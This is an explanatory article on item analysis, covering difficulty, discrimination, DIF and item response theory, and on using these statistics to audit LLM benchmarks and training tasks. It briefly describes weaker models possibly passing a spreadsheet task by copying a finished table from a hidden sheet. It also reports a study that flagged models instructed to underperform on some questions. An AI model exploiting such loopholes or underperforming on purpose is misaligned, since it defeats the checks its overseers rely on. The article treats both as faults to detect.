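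*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a different check on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro. It splits the models into two halves by owner and calculates separately for each half which questions favour which family. If the flags were pure noise, a question in the top fifth for DIF in one half would have a 20% chance of being in the top fifth in the other. The study then takes 50 questions per benchmark that are in the top fifth in both halves, pairs each with a similar question that is in the top fifth in neither, and has two language models describe the content of both without knowing which is which. ACT's panels might learn more if they worked this way, since reviewers who know that a question has been flagged will tend to look for a way to explain the flag away or for something in the question to blame.

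*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how models do on the same questions in English and in other languages, and it found large DIF. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, an average of 48% of the questions had significant DIF against English. On MMLU the average was 32%, but the share reached 69% in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was about 22 percentage points for a question that a model would otherwise have an even chance of getting right. ETS's category C begins at about 15 points on the same scale.

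These figures come from a different statistical method than ACT's, so the percentages of flagged questions aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that translating a task often turns it into a different one. One reason, according to ETS, is that a common word in one language may become a specialised word in another. A developer who translates training tasks into other languages should therefore not assume that the hard ones stay hard, or that the grader still accepts every correct answer.

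### First names in a rubric

ETS prohibits stereotypes in wrong answers as well as right ones. An examinee who picks an answer believes it is correct, so picking one based on a stereotype may strengthen their belief in the stereotype. This is a fairly minor worry in an exam, because it lasts a few hours and examinees usually don't learn which answers earned the point.

A fairness problem is much larger in reinforcement learning than in an exam, because the reward changes the model. The disagreement over "Mr." and "Mrs." at the 1998 panels concerned exam questions, where the wrong form of address might distract a few children for a moment. Suppose instead that a contractor writes a rubric for replies to customer complaints, and it rewards greeting the customer by first name. Each rollout that does so earns a higher score, and the update makes the habit more likely. The model may then use first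 names with customers in countries where people find that rude, and neither they nor the company using the model will have seen the rubric.

The judging model can add assumptions even if the rubric has none. Similarly, ETS says that essay-scoring software trained on biased human scores will tend to produce scores with the same bias. A judging model that has learned to score one culture's idea of a polite letter higher would pass that bias on to the model in training.

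The mechanism is clear, but the size of the effect isn't. A single rubric among thousands probably does very little. The danger is a convention that most of the rubrics share, perhaps because one project manager trained all the contractors or they all copied one model answer. Reviewers who check one task at a time will miss it, since each rubric looks reasonable by itself.

Test developers check for fairness across a whole test as well as question by question. The publisher of the 1998 maths questions worried about "form bias", meaning that questions that were acceptable one by one might be unacceptable when too many similar ones appeared in the same test booklet. ETS likewise accepts a picture of a woman cooking, provided that the test as a whole doesn't show women only in traditional roles. For AI tasks, someone from a different country from the authors should read a sample of perhaps 50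 rubrics from the set side by side and list the habits they all reward. The authors can then delete the criteria that nobody meant to teach. For the criteria they keep, they can say in the prompt where the customer lives.

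## How do pretesting and item statistics expose a faulty question?

Reviewers can judge a question by reading it, but a DIF analysis needs answers from several hundred people. Test developers collect those answers in the unscored pretest. The answers also show whether the question works, and they can expose faults that writers, editors and review panels missed.

### Hiding new questions in a live exam

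Aspiring nurses in the United States answer between 85 and 150 questions on the NCLEX, NCSBN's licensing exam. Fifteen of those questions don't count, according to ATI (2026), a company that prepares nursing students for the exam. NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) explains that the computer leaves them out when it estimates a candidate's ability and decides who passes. They make up 10% to 18% of the exam, depending on its length.

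Examinees don't know which questions are being pretested. The SAT, an American university admissions test, can have pretest questions at any point, with extra time to answer them. An executive explained why students aren't told in College Board's *Your Commonly Asked Digital SAT Questions*: "If students knew which ones they were, they wouldn't take them seriously." If many students rushed a pretest question, it would look harder than it is, and it might separate careful students from careless ones instead of strong students from weak ones.

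Pretesting takes up examinees' time and shows each question to hundreds of people who may remember it. Test developers would skip pretesting if experts could predict how a question will perform by reading it.

### Why the author's estimate isn't enough

In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar tested whether four ETS test developers, with three to 20 years of experience, could predict how questions from a test of written English would perform. In seven three-hour training sessions they made predictions, compared them with the real figures, and discussed the differences. They then rated 100 more questions. By the end they agreed closely with one another, which is not surprising, since they discussed each question before rating it. But their ratings weren't accurate enough to replace pretesting. Bejar thought that would require a correlation of about 0.80 with the real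 figures, roughly how well a question's difficulty on one occasion matches its difficulty on another. The combined ratings hadn't reached 0.50 during the first round of training, and Bejar concluded that the final ones didn't come near 0.80 either.

More recent studies have also found that teachers predict question difficulty poorly. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to estimate the percentage of students who would correctly answer each of 112 true/false questions on machine learning. The rank correlations between their estimates and the real results ranged from −0.01 to 0.24. Guessing the average percentage for every question would have produced smaller errors than any of the professors made. This comparison is a bit harsh, because the professors had never taught the courses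 and had seen only one real result, so they didn't know the average. But Kibble and Johnson (2011), in *Are faculty predictions or item taxonomies useful for estimating the outcome*, asked eight physiology lecturers to label their own exam questions as easy, moderate or hard, and the labels also correlated only weakly with the results.

Experts can sometimes predict difficulty well. *An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise* (Enright and Bejar, 1989) found that expert writers were "quite good" at predicting the difficulty of analogy questions, perhaps because much of that difficulty comes from the vocabulary, which a writer can see. *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (Attali, Saldivia and colleagues, 2014) argues that experts do better when they compare questions than when they rate each one separately. Language models don't seem to be a reliable substitute yet. *Take Out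 Your Calculators* (2026) found that when researchers asked models directly what percentage of pupils would solve NAEP maths problems, the correlations with real results were close to zero, although simulating individual pupils worked better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that more capable models tend to treat most questions as easy.

Even an author with perfect judgement would need a pretest, because authors estimate the difficulty of the question they meant to write. An author who accidentally marks the wrong option as correct will predict how many people would choose the option that is actually correct.

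### Difficulty and discrimination by hand

The simplest statistic is item difficulty, or p:

p = number of examinees who answer correctly ÷ number who answer

A high p means an easy question, so the name is misleading, but it is the standard one.

Discrimination is how strongly success on a question goes with success on the rest of the test. The oldest way to measure it is to rank examinees by total score and compare the top group with the bottom group:

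D = p in the top group − p in the bottom group

Each group usually contains 27% of the examinees because some research suggests that this gives the most useful comparison. NBME notes that people often round it to 25%.

D ignores everyone in the middle. The point-biserial correlation uses all the scores:

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p × (1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average total score of examinees who got the question right, M₀ is the average for those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all total scores. The result runs from −1 to 1. Test developers also use the biserial correlation, a related measure that is always at least 25% larger for the same data, so a threshold for one doesn't suit the other.

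Suppose ten pupils take a ten-question quiz, and the teacher wants to check one of the questions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Pupil | Total score | This question | Score on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Right | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | Right | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | Right | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | Wrong | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | Right | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | Right | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | Wrong | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | Wrong | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | Right | 2 |
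| 10 | 2 | Wrong | 2 |

Six of the ten pupils got it right, so p is 0.6. The top and bottom groups have three pupils each, because 27% of ten rounds to three. All three in the top group got it right and one in the bottom group did, so D is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67.

The six pupils who answered correctly have an average total of 7, and the four who answered incorrectly have an average of 4.5. The standard deviation of the totals is 2.32, so the point-biserial correlation is (7 − 4.5) ÷ 2.32 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.53.

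This figure is too high because the total includes the question itself, so pupils who got it right have an extra point. If all ten questions were coin tosses, each would still have a correlation of about 0.32 with the total, although the quiz would measure nothing. The item-rest correlation avoids this problem by using the score on the other questions. In the last column, the averages are 6 and 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.11, so the correlation falls to 1.5 ÷ 2.11 × √0.24, or 0.35. The correction matters much less on a long test. With 100 coin tosses, the false correlation would be only 0.10.

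### Thresholds

NBME says that questions with a p above 0.95 or below 0.30 provide little information about the examinees as a whole. *Trusting Your Test Results* (2018), a short guide for medical teachers, gives the same limits but calls such questions too easy or too hard. Meyer, Pollock and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing student learning in quantum computing*, prefer a p between 0.3 and 0.9. They also want an item-rest correlation of at least 0.2, and preferably 0.3.

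These numbers are conventions, and there are good reasons to depart from them. A p of 0.5 is acceptable on a question with five options, but random guessing would produce the same p on a true/false question. If 97% of nursing candidates know that they must check a patient's identity before giving a drug, a question about it does little to rank candidates, but an exam board may still want it to identify the 3% who shouldn't be giving drugs.

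The estimates are also uncertain. With 100 examinees, the standard error of a discrimination value is about 0.1. A question that scores 0.15 in such a pretest could easily have a true value of 0.3, so a strict cut-off at 0.2 would discard some good questions.

### What the wrong answers reveal

Two questions can have the same p and the same discrimination even though only one is sound. To tell them apart, test developers count how often strong and weak examinees chose each option. NBME shows what to look for by printing results for five sample questions, without their wording. Its strong group is the top 25% on the whole test, and its weak group is the bottom 25%.

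In the first sample, the answer key says B:

| Who chose what (%) | A | B (key) | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group | 1 | 1 | 91 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak group | 20 | 6 | 51 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Everyone | 9 | 2 | 76 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The question has a p of 0.02 and a discrimination (D) of −0.21, but 91% of the strong group chose C, so somebody almost certainly entered the wrong key. A developer who looked only at p and D might discard the question as impossibly hard. With C as the key, p becomes 0.76 and D becomes 0.40 (0.91 − 0.51). NBME advises asking a subject expert to confirm the new key, and sees no reason to change anything else before scoring the question.

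The third and fourth samples are the most instructive pair. Both have C as the key, a p of 0.34 and a discrimination of 0.30:

| Who chose what (%) | A | B | C (key) | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third sample, strong group | 44 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third sample, weak group | 20 | 15 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Fourth sample, strong group | 18 | 10 | 51 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth sample, weak group | 24 | 24 | 21 | 25 | 4 | 2 |

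In the third sample, the strong examinees ruled out every option except A and C and split almost evenly between those two. A may be a second correct answer. If an expert confirms that A is definitely wrong, and the question was meant to be this hard, the examiners can score it as it stands.

In the fourth sample, strong examinees who missed the correct answer spread out over three wrong options, and weak examinees chose each wrong option at least as often as strong ones did. The question is simply hard. If nobody had intended it to be hard, NBME would still check the wording.

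Subtracting the weak group's percentage from the strong group's for each option makes the difference easier to see. In the fourth sample, the key scores +30, and the five wrong options score −6, −14, −8, −2 and 0. The six differences must add up to zero because everyone chooses one option, so the key's 30 points come entirely from wrong options that attracted more of the weak group. Option B alone accounts for 14 of them. Findley (1954), in *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics*, justified reading the wrong options in this way. In the third sample, wrong option A scores +24, which means it attracted more of the strong group than the weak group and so reduced the question's discrimination.

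The fifth sample is worse. The key is D:

| Who chose what (%) | A | B | C | D (key) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group | 10 | 43 | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| Weak group | 23 | 36 | 12 | 26 | 3 |
| Everyone | 17 | 43 | 7 | 31 | 2 |

Here even the strong group slightly prefers B to the key, D. NBME calls this a classic example of a question that probably has two correct answers, and says nobody should score it until an expert has reviewed it. NBME also reports a discrimination of −0.09, which can't be right if the table is. The strong group chose D more often than the weak group did, and the overall figure of 31% implies that about 29% of the people in between chose it, so the discrimination must be positive. The strong group's split between B and D is enough reason to suspect the question, whatever the discrimination.

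The remaining sample has a milder problem. Its p of 0.74 and discrimination of 0.33 are good, but two of its five wrong options were almost never chosen. Writers could replace those options, although NBME warns that this can change a question's difficulty unpredictably. Deleting them might be simpler, since Rodriguez found that three options are usually enough.

Option tables are unreliable with few examinees. With 200, each group has 50 people, and the 24-point gap for option A in the third sample would be nearly three standard errors wide. With 40, each group would have ten, and the same gap could be chance. Larger programmes can avoid dividing people into groups. *A Graphical Approach to Item Analysis* (Livingston and Dorans, 2004) describes smoothed curves that show how popular each option is at every score level.

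### Item response theory

A question's p depends on who answers it. The same question might have a p of 0.8 among final-year medical students and 0.5 among first-years. *Trusting Your Test Results* therefore advises teachers to pilot their questions again when they move an exam from medical students to qualified doctors in training.

Item response theory (IRT) gets around the problem by placing people and questions on a single scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is:

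P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Theta (θ) is the person's ability, usually on a scale where the average examinee is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises around that point.

Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) gives an example question with a = 1.5 and b = 1. An average examinee has an 18% chance of answering it correctly, an examinee with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance.

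The model also shows how much a question helps to measure a given person, a quantity called information. Newsom (2025) gives the general formula as the square of the curve's slope divided by P(1 − P). The slope of the two-parameter curve is a × P(1 − P), so the information simplifies to:

I = a² × P(1 − P)

For the Iowa question, this gives:

| Ability (θ) | Chance of a right answer | Information |
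|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.10 |

Information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of a person's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Forty questions like this one would give a standard error of 0.21 for a person with an ability of 1, but 0.50 for a person with an ability of −1. The weaker person would get nearly all of them wrong, so their score would show little except that the test was too hard for them.

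A question's information depends on the square of its discrimination, a, so a question with half the discrimination gives a quarter of the information at its peak. An exam would need four times as many such questions to be equally precise.

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so the computer that runs the NCLEX looks for questions that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. To do this, NCSBN needs to know each question's difficulty before using it. An exam that only has to decide who passes should have most of its questions at a difficulty near the pass mark. The same product is also relevant to how hard a training task should be in reinforcement learning.

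Option tables are still needed alongside IRT, because the two-parameter model uses only whether each answer was right and so would barely distinguish NBME's third and fourth samples. The model also guarantees a stable b only if the curve fits the data, and DIF is one way the fit can fail.

Item response theory also needs more examinees, but researchers disagree about how many. *Recovery of two- and three-parameter logistic item characteristic curves* found, using simulated data, that 500 examinees and 30 questions were adequate for some purposes. With a third parameter for guessing, highly accurate results required about 1,000 examinees and 60 questions. *The Effects of Test Length and Sample Size on Item Parameters* (2017) found that 150 to 750 examinees could be enough, depending on the length of the test and the model. *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* recommends simulating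 the planned study first.

Classroom-sized groups are clearly too small for estimating discrimination. In simulations reported in *Estimability before accuracy*, the typical error in the estimate was 1.29 with 40 examinees and 0.36 with 200, when the true values were no higher than about 2. With 40 examinees, more than half of the simulations produced no usable answer. Running such an analysis on a handful of AI models presents the same difficulty.

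### One question, four versions

Developers rarely publish the history of a single question, but Meyer and colleagues did so for Item 15 of a 20-question test of quantum computing. They spent more time revising and discussing it than they spent on the other 19 questions combined.

Item 15 is about a CNOT gate, an operation on two qubits, the quantum versions of bits. The gate flips the "target" qubit when the "control" qubit is 1. It can also change the control, an effect called phase kickback, though some students assume that the control never changes, as in an ordinary circuit. The gate can also entangle the two qubits, which means that neither qubit's state can be written separately in the usual notation.

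| Version | Students | Answered correctly | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 271 | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Spring and summer 2024 | 621 | In the preferred range | 0.14 |
| Autumn 2024 | 346 | 3% | 0.19 |
| 2025 | 777 | 23% | About 0.3 |

The first version was mainly meant to collect reactions. Interviews with six students and six lecturers showed that the word "effect" was ambiguous, that "can" confused people, and that courses differed in how they treated measurement. Some students couldn't tell from the diagram when the measurement happened.

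The second version fixed these problems and had an excellent p, so a developer who looked only at difficulty would have kept it. But its correlation with the rest of the test was too low. A graph of answers by total score showed that, among the lower two-thirds of students, the share answering correctly stayed flat or even fell as scores rose. The weakest students often guessed correctly, while middling students knew enough to choose a tempting wrong answer. The team also interviewed 30 students and found that some could reach the right answer without understanding the qubit's state just before the measurement.

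They therefore split the question into two parts, one about the state before the measurement and one about the state after. Students had to get both right, which cut the chance of guessing correctly to 4%. Only 3%, about ten students, succeeded. The correct answer to the first part was "none of these", and a graph of the answers suggested that students were reluctant to choose it, even when they got the second part right. Interviews confirmed this and showed that students who had rightly rejected every other option then doubted themselves.

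For the last version, the team added an option saying that the qubit's state can't be written in the usual notation. The share of correct answers rose from 3% to 23%, and students who scored higher on the other questions were now steadily more likely to answer this one correctly. Different students took each version, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but differences between classes are unlikely to explain such a large jump.

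The final question would still fail a mechanical check because its p is below 0.3 and its most popular wrong answer is most common among above-average students, much like option A in NBME's third sample. Meyer and colleagues kept it because its discrimination was strong, success rose steadily with students' other scores, and the common wrong answers matched misconceptions they had expected. They had considered dropping the question after the third version, but tried once more partly because phase kickback is central to many quantum algorithms.

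### What the numbers can't settle

Item statistics can help a developer find a faulty question without identifying the fault. According to NBME, a discrimination near or below zero might come from a wrong key, a cue that helps weak examinees guess, wording that forces nearly everyone to guess, or a question that measures something different from the rest of the test. If a question's p changes sharply over the years, the question may have leaked, its medical content may be out of date, or teachers may have stopped covering the topic. In the quantum study, the graph suggested that students were avoiding "none of these", but it took interviews to show that they were second-guessing themselves.

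Discrimination also depends on the other questions being sound. If the longest option is correct in nine of a quiz's ten questions, testwise pupils will get high totals, and the one question that requires knowledge may have the lowest discrimination. A teacher who trusted the statistics would then delete the only good question. DIF analysis also depends on the other questions being sound.

Even on a sound test, dropping every question with low discrimination can narrow what the test measures. Suppose a maths test has 16 algebra questions and four geometry questions. Any two questions on the same topic have a correlation of 0.2, and any two on different topics have a correlation of 0.1. The item-rest correlation is then about 0.39 for each algebra question and 0.25 for each geometry question, so a developer who requires at least 0.3 will remove all the geometry. Yet the same four questions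 would have correlations of about 0.41 on a test of 20 geometry questions. Their correlations were low because algebra questions outnumbered them, not because they were bad questions. Developers can avoid this by comparing each question only with others on its topic, and by using the exam's blueprint to decide how many geometry questions to keep.

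## Do item statistics work when the test-takers are AI models?

A nursing board can try a new question on hundreds of candidates, but someone writing a training task may have only half a dozen models, some of them closely related. Researchers have begun to calculate item statistics from models' answers, mostly on public benchmarks that dozens of models have already attempted. The statistics find faulty questions on those benchmarks, but only a small part of the method works with a handful of models.

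### MMLU and MMLU-Pro, question by question

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each model's answer to each question, because an average score hides faulty questions. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 benchmark questions.

OpenEval's researchers analysed how 66 models from before November 2023 answered 567 MMLU questions, and how 72 models from after June 2024 answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They treated each model as an examinee and calculated each question's item-rest correlation, the statistic used for the ten pupils in the previous section. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, and stronger groups of models generally did better on it. Two others had values near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark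 did worse on these.

The pattern is easier to see with the questions sorted by how many models got them right:

| Share of models correct | MMLU questions | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro questions | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
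| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The remaining 22 MMLU-Pro questions have no discrimination value because every model got the same result on them.

The top row is the most suspicious. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. On a quarter of the questions, fewer than 20% of the models answered correctly, which means something drew them to an option marked wrong. That could be a tempting distractor or an error in the answer key.

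MMLU-Pro discriminates better on average in every row, as its developers intended, although the two benchmarks were tested on different models. Some of its questions still discriminated poorly, even though experts had reviewed the benchmark. Expert review therefore seems to miss some faults in AI benchmarks that show up only in the answers, as it does with exams.

The researchers also checked whether the results depend on which models take the test. They enlarged the MMLU-Pro pool to 122 models, drew 1,000 random samples of 72 from it, and recalculated everything each time. The new discrimination values had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. Leaving out all the models from any one of 17 developers changed the values even less. This is a fairly weak check, because the original 72 models were part of the larger pool and the biggest developer supplied only 27 of the 122.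 The values for single questions are also less certain than the correlation suggests, with a typical standard error of about 0.07. A question measured at 0.15 could have a true value anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.29.

### Puzzles that sorted themselves by animal

OpenEval found a different kind of fault in bAbI, a set of simple puzzles for language models. One type tests basic deduction. For example, a model might be given the facts that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and have to work out what Emily is afraid of.

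The researchers grouped about 1,000 of these puzzles by which models tended to solve them together. The groups largely followed the animal in the answer, which should not happen if the puzzles differ only in how much deduction they need. One group held all the puzzles whose answer was "sheep", another held nearly all the "wolf" puzzles, and a third held the mice and cats. Only nine puzzles fell outside their animal's group. Many models were probably partly guessing, with each tending to guess a particular animal.

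A reviewer who read any one of these puzzles would find nothing wrong, because the flaw is in the set as a whole. A task author can look for this kind of flaw with a single model. If an author generates 200 spreadsheet tasks from one template, and the model passes mostly when the region with weak revenue is in the last row, the model has probably learned something about the template instead of about revenue.

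### Finding wrong keys

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used models' answers to search for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions. In some of the benchmarks, the model must pick the best of several replies to a user. One question of this kind is about business etiquette in Japan, and the reply marked as best says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

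Land and Bikel fitted a version of IRT in which even a very strong model can have a limited chance of matching the key. For each question, they compared two explanations of the answers of 114 models, one in which stronger models match the key more often and one in which they match it less often. They treated a question as more suspicious the better the second explanation fit compared with the first.

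After Land and Bikel set aside questions with no single best answer, 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions had a wrong key, as did 95% of the top 200. The ordinary item-rest correlation did just as well on the first 100 and reached 88% on the first 200, so a task author who wants to find only the worst cases doesn't need the more elaborate model.

The figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong, and it may share the opinions of the other strong models whose disagreement with those keys made them suspect. Land and Bikel read the top questions themselves and found that GPT-5.4 spotted many real errors, though it sometimes judged a key correct when the question was a matter of taste.

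Their method also raises false alarms. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answer keys two independent experts had confirmed. On those six, weak models guessed almost at random and strong models agreed on a plausible wrong option. The middling students in the quantum computing study made the same kind of mistake. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged questions as candidates for human review, not as confirmed errors.

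*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flagged the 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks whose results agreed least with the results on other questions. Experts then read the flagged questions and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On a question about what Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream, from the school maths benchmark GSM8K, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question writes prices with two decimals. In a safety benchmark question, a user asks for a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that didn't recognise "bird" as slang for a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better, because their stories contained no stereotype.

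Grader faults seem to be common. The team found about 30 faulty questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and all but two were faulty because of the grader. Committees that write multiple-choice exams have little need to worry about this, but people who write training tasks do, because their graders have to recognise a correct answer in any form.

### Small studies

Several groups have calculated the same statistics with about a dozen models. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (*EduArt*, 2026) gave 12 models 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American exams. The average discrimination was 0.51, and 82% of the questions counted as good discriminators. That is much higher than most classroom tests achieve, probably because the models ranged from small, cheap ones to some of the best then available. Questions more easily separate test-takers whose abilities differ widely.

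In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), 12 models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All 12 were right on 143 questions and all 12 were wrong on five, so more than a third of the benchmark did not distinguish between the models. An item that k of the 12 models pass separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs of models, which is 36 pairs if half the models pass and 11 if only one fails.

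With even fewer models, the estimates become very noisy. Suppose a team calculates item-rest correlations for 30 questions from only seven models, and the true correlation for every question is 0.61. By chance, about five of the estimates would fall below 0.2, and a team that used 0.2 as its cutoff would discard those good questions.

### One task, eight models

Suppose an author tries the spreadsheet task on eight models, which have also attempted 100 other tasks. (The numbers are invented.)

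| Model | Passes on the other tasks | This task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Pass |
| 2 | 45 | Pass |
| 3 | 50 | Fail |
| 4 | 55 | Pass |
| 5 | 60 | Fail |
| 6 | 65 | Fail |
| 7 | 70 | Fail |
| 8 | 75 | Fail |

The three models that passed average 46.7 on the other tasks, and the five that failed average 64. The formula from the previous section gives a correlation of about −0.73. The best models fail and the worst succeed, so the author should check three things before blaming the models:

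- **A wrong key.** The reference solution may have left the refunds in. Weaker models that overlook refunds would then match it, and stronger models that subtract them would fail. The author should redo the reference solution from scratch and see whether the five failed tables agree with one another.
- **An unstated requirement.** The stronger models may have added a row of totals at the bottom, which a manager would welcome and the grader rejects.
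- **A loophole.** The workbook may contain a hidden sheet with the finished table, and the three weaker models may have copied it. Their rollouts would show this.

At the nine minutes per rollout that Auriel needs, reading all eight takes a little over an hour.

The pattern could also be luck. If passing had nothing to do with ability, three passes could fall on eight models in 56 equally likely ways. Only two of those, models 1, 2 and 3 or models 1, 2 and 4, are at least as lopsided as this one, so the chance is 1 in 28. An author with a few hundred tasks will see some results like this by luck, but the tasks that produce them are still the best ones to read first.

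Eight models are much worse at showing that a task is sound. Suppose the task's true discrimination is 0.3, a respectable value for an exam question. The usual approximation for the error in a correlation gives these results:

- The measured value would have to be above about 0.71 before the author could rule out zero at the usual 5% level.
- A task with a true value of 0.3 would clear that bar only about one time in ten.
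- About one time in four, it would come out negative.
- If the author happened to measure exactly 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.83.

An author would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of telling a true value of 0.3 from zero. Erdil and colleagues' longer estimate implies $7.50 per rollout, so one attempt by each model would cost about $640, more than the $480 for the first training run on the task. With eight models, a strongly negative value is a good reason to investigate, but a mildly positive one provides almost no information.

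### How many models are enough?

Land and Bikel tested this by repeating their search with fewer models, always keeping a spread from weak to strong:

| Models in the pool | Wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious questions |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Seven models look surprisingly useful here, but these are the 100 worst questions out of about 21,000. A wrong answer key is easy to detect when every strong model rejects it. An author with 50 tasks has far fewer extreme cases to find, and more of the flags will come from chance.

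Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 AI models from at least ten organisations. Full IRT models need even more test-takers, as they do with students. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt to fit IRT models to results from 15 AI models. The two-parameter version did not converge, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, on a scale where nearly all test-takers should lie between −3 and 3.

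Even with a large pool of models, the questions with the best statistics can be worse than they look. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into two halves and chose the 25 most discriminating questions in one half. When they recalculated those questions' discrimination using the other half, the questions on one benchmark kept only 28% of it, and those on another kept 38%. Some questions had looked excellent because they happened to separate the models in the first half well. When the team added prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards the average, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

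With enough data, IRT does prove useful in practice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten questions. A program chose the questions one at a time to suit the model, as the NCLEX computer does for nurses. They also looked for models that fail easy questions and pass hard ones, which can be a sign of cheating in human exams. This check flagged at least 80% of the models that the team had told to be unusually cautious on only some of the questions.

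### Models that resemble one another

The calculations for eight models assume that each one is a separate test-taker, but many models are near copies of one another. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed answers from 1,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that only 869 were distinct, from 50 combinations of model family and size. They also split the 1,000 at random into two halves and estimated the difficulty of every MMLU question from each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. This is less impressive than it sounds, because related models, which tend to give similar answers, ended up in both halves.

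In the eight-model example, the three models that passed could be small models from the same family. They might share a habit, such as leaving out the totals row, that happens to help them pass. The three passes would then amount to one piece of evidence about the task. Eight models are too few for a DIF analysis to show whether this happened.

Land and Bikel dealt with the problem by leaving out any model whose pattern of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more with another model's. They still warn that the remaining 114 models count for fewer than 114 independent test-takers. An author with a small budget would learn more by testing eight models from eight developers than 20 models from two.

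### Why more rollouts don't add test-takers

Running eight models ten times each gives 80 results but only eight different abilities to compare, because the ten rollouts of one model all come from a test-taker of the same ability. With 80 independent examinees, a measured discrimination of 0.3 would be clearly above zero, with a plausible range of about 0.09 to 0.49, but that range doesn't apply to these 80 results.

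Repeated rollouts are useful for measuring how hard a task is for a particular agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes two code repair tasks from the same software project that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once, so the second task is harder for that agent. Ten rollouts give a much better estimate of this difficulty than one does. But you can't tell from them whether a stronger agent would do better on the second task. If it wouldn't, the task may be broken.

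With only one model, discrimination can't be calculated in the usual way, which is to compare each pupil's result on a question with their total score on the test. A rollout attempts only one task, so it has no total score. Combining rollouts from different tasks to create one would be arbitrary, because nothing links a particular rollout on one task to a particular rollout on another.

Some researchers create varied test-takers from one model by telling it to play different people. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, had models answer workplace dilemmas as many invented police officers and applied a form of IRT to the answers, most of which came from one small model. This method suited their purpose of studying how stable such roles are. Role-play would be a poor way to test a spreadsheet task, because a small model playing an expert accountant still has only a small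 model's ability.

### Which models should take the test?

An exam board knows who its test-takers are. The author of a training task has to choose, and the choice affects the result.

IRT doesn't remove the choice, because its estimates carry over to new test-takers only if the same curve fits them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which found large DIF between translations, also found that a question's difficulty is much more stable across languages than its discrimination. So a question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili.

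*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that high school politics and psychology were among the MMLU subjects that best separated its models, while college maths and abstract algebra were among the worst. The algebra questions aren't necessarily bad, because questions that nearly every model gets wrong can't separate the models, and the same questions might work very well on a stronger group. The paper presents its figures as a description of the questions and these particular models together.

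Groups of models also change much faster than groups of students. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, and 373 of its 1,000 questions in the OpenEval sample were each answered correctly by at least 80% of models released after June 2024. A nursing board can usually rely on a question's statistics for years, but Truong and colleagues advise adding new models to the pool every three months.

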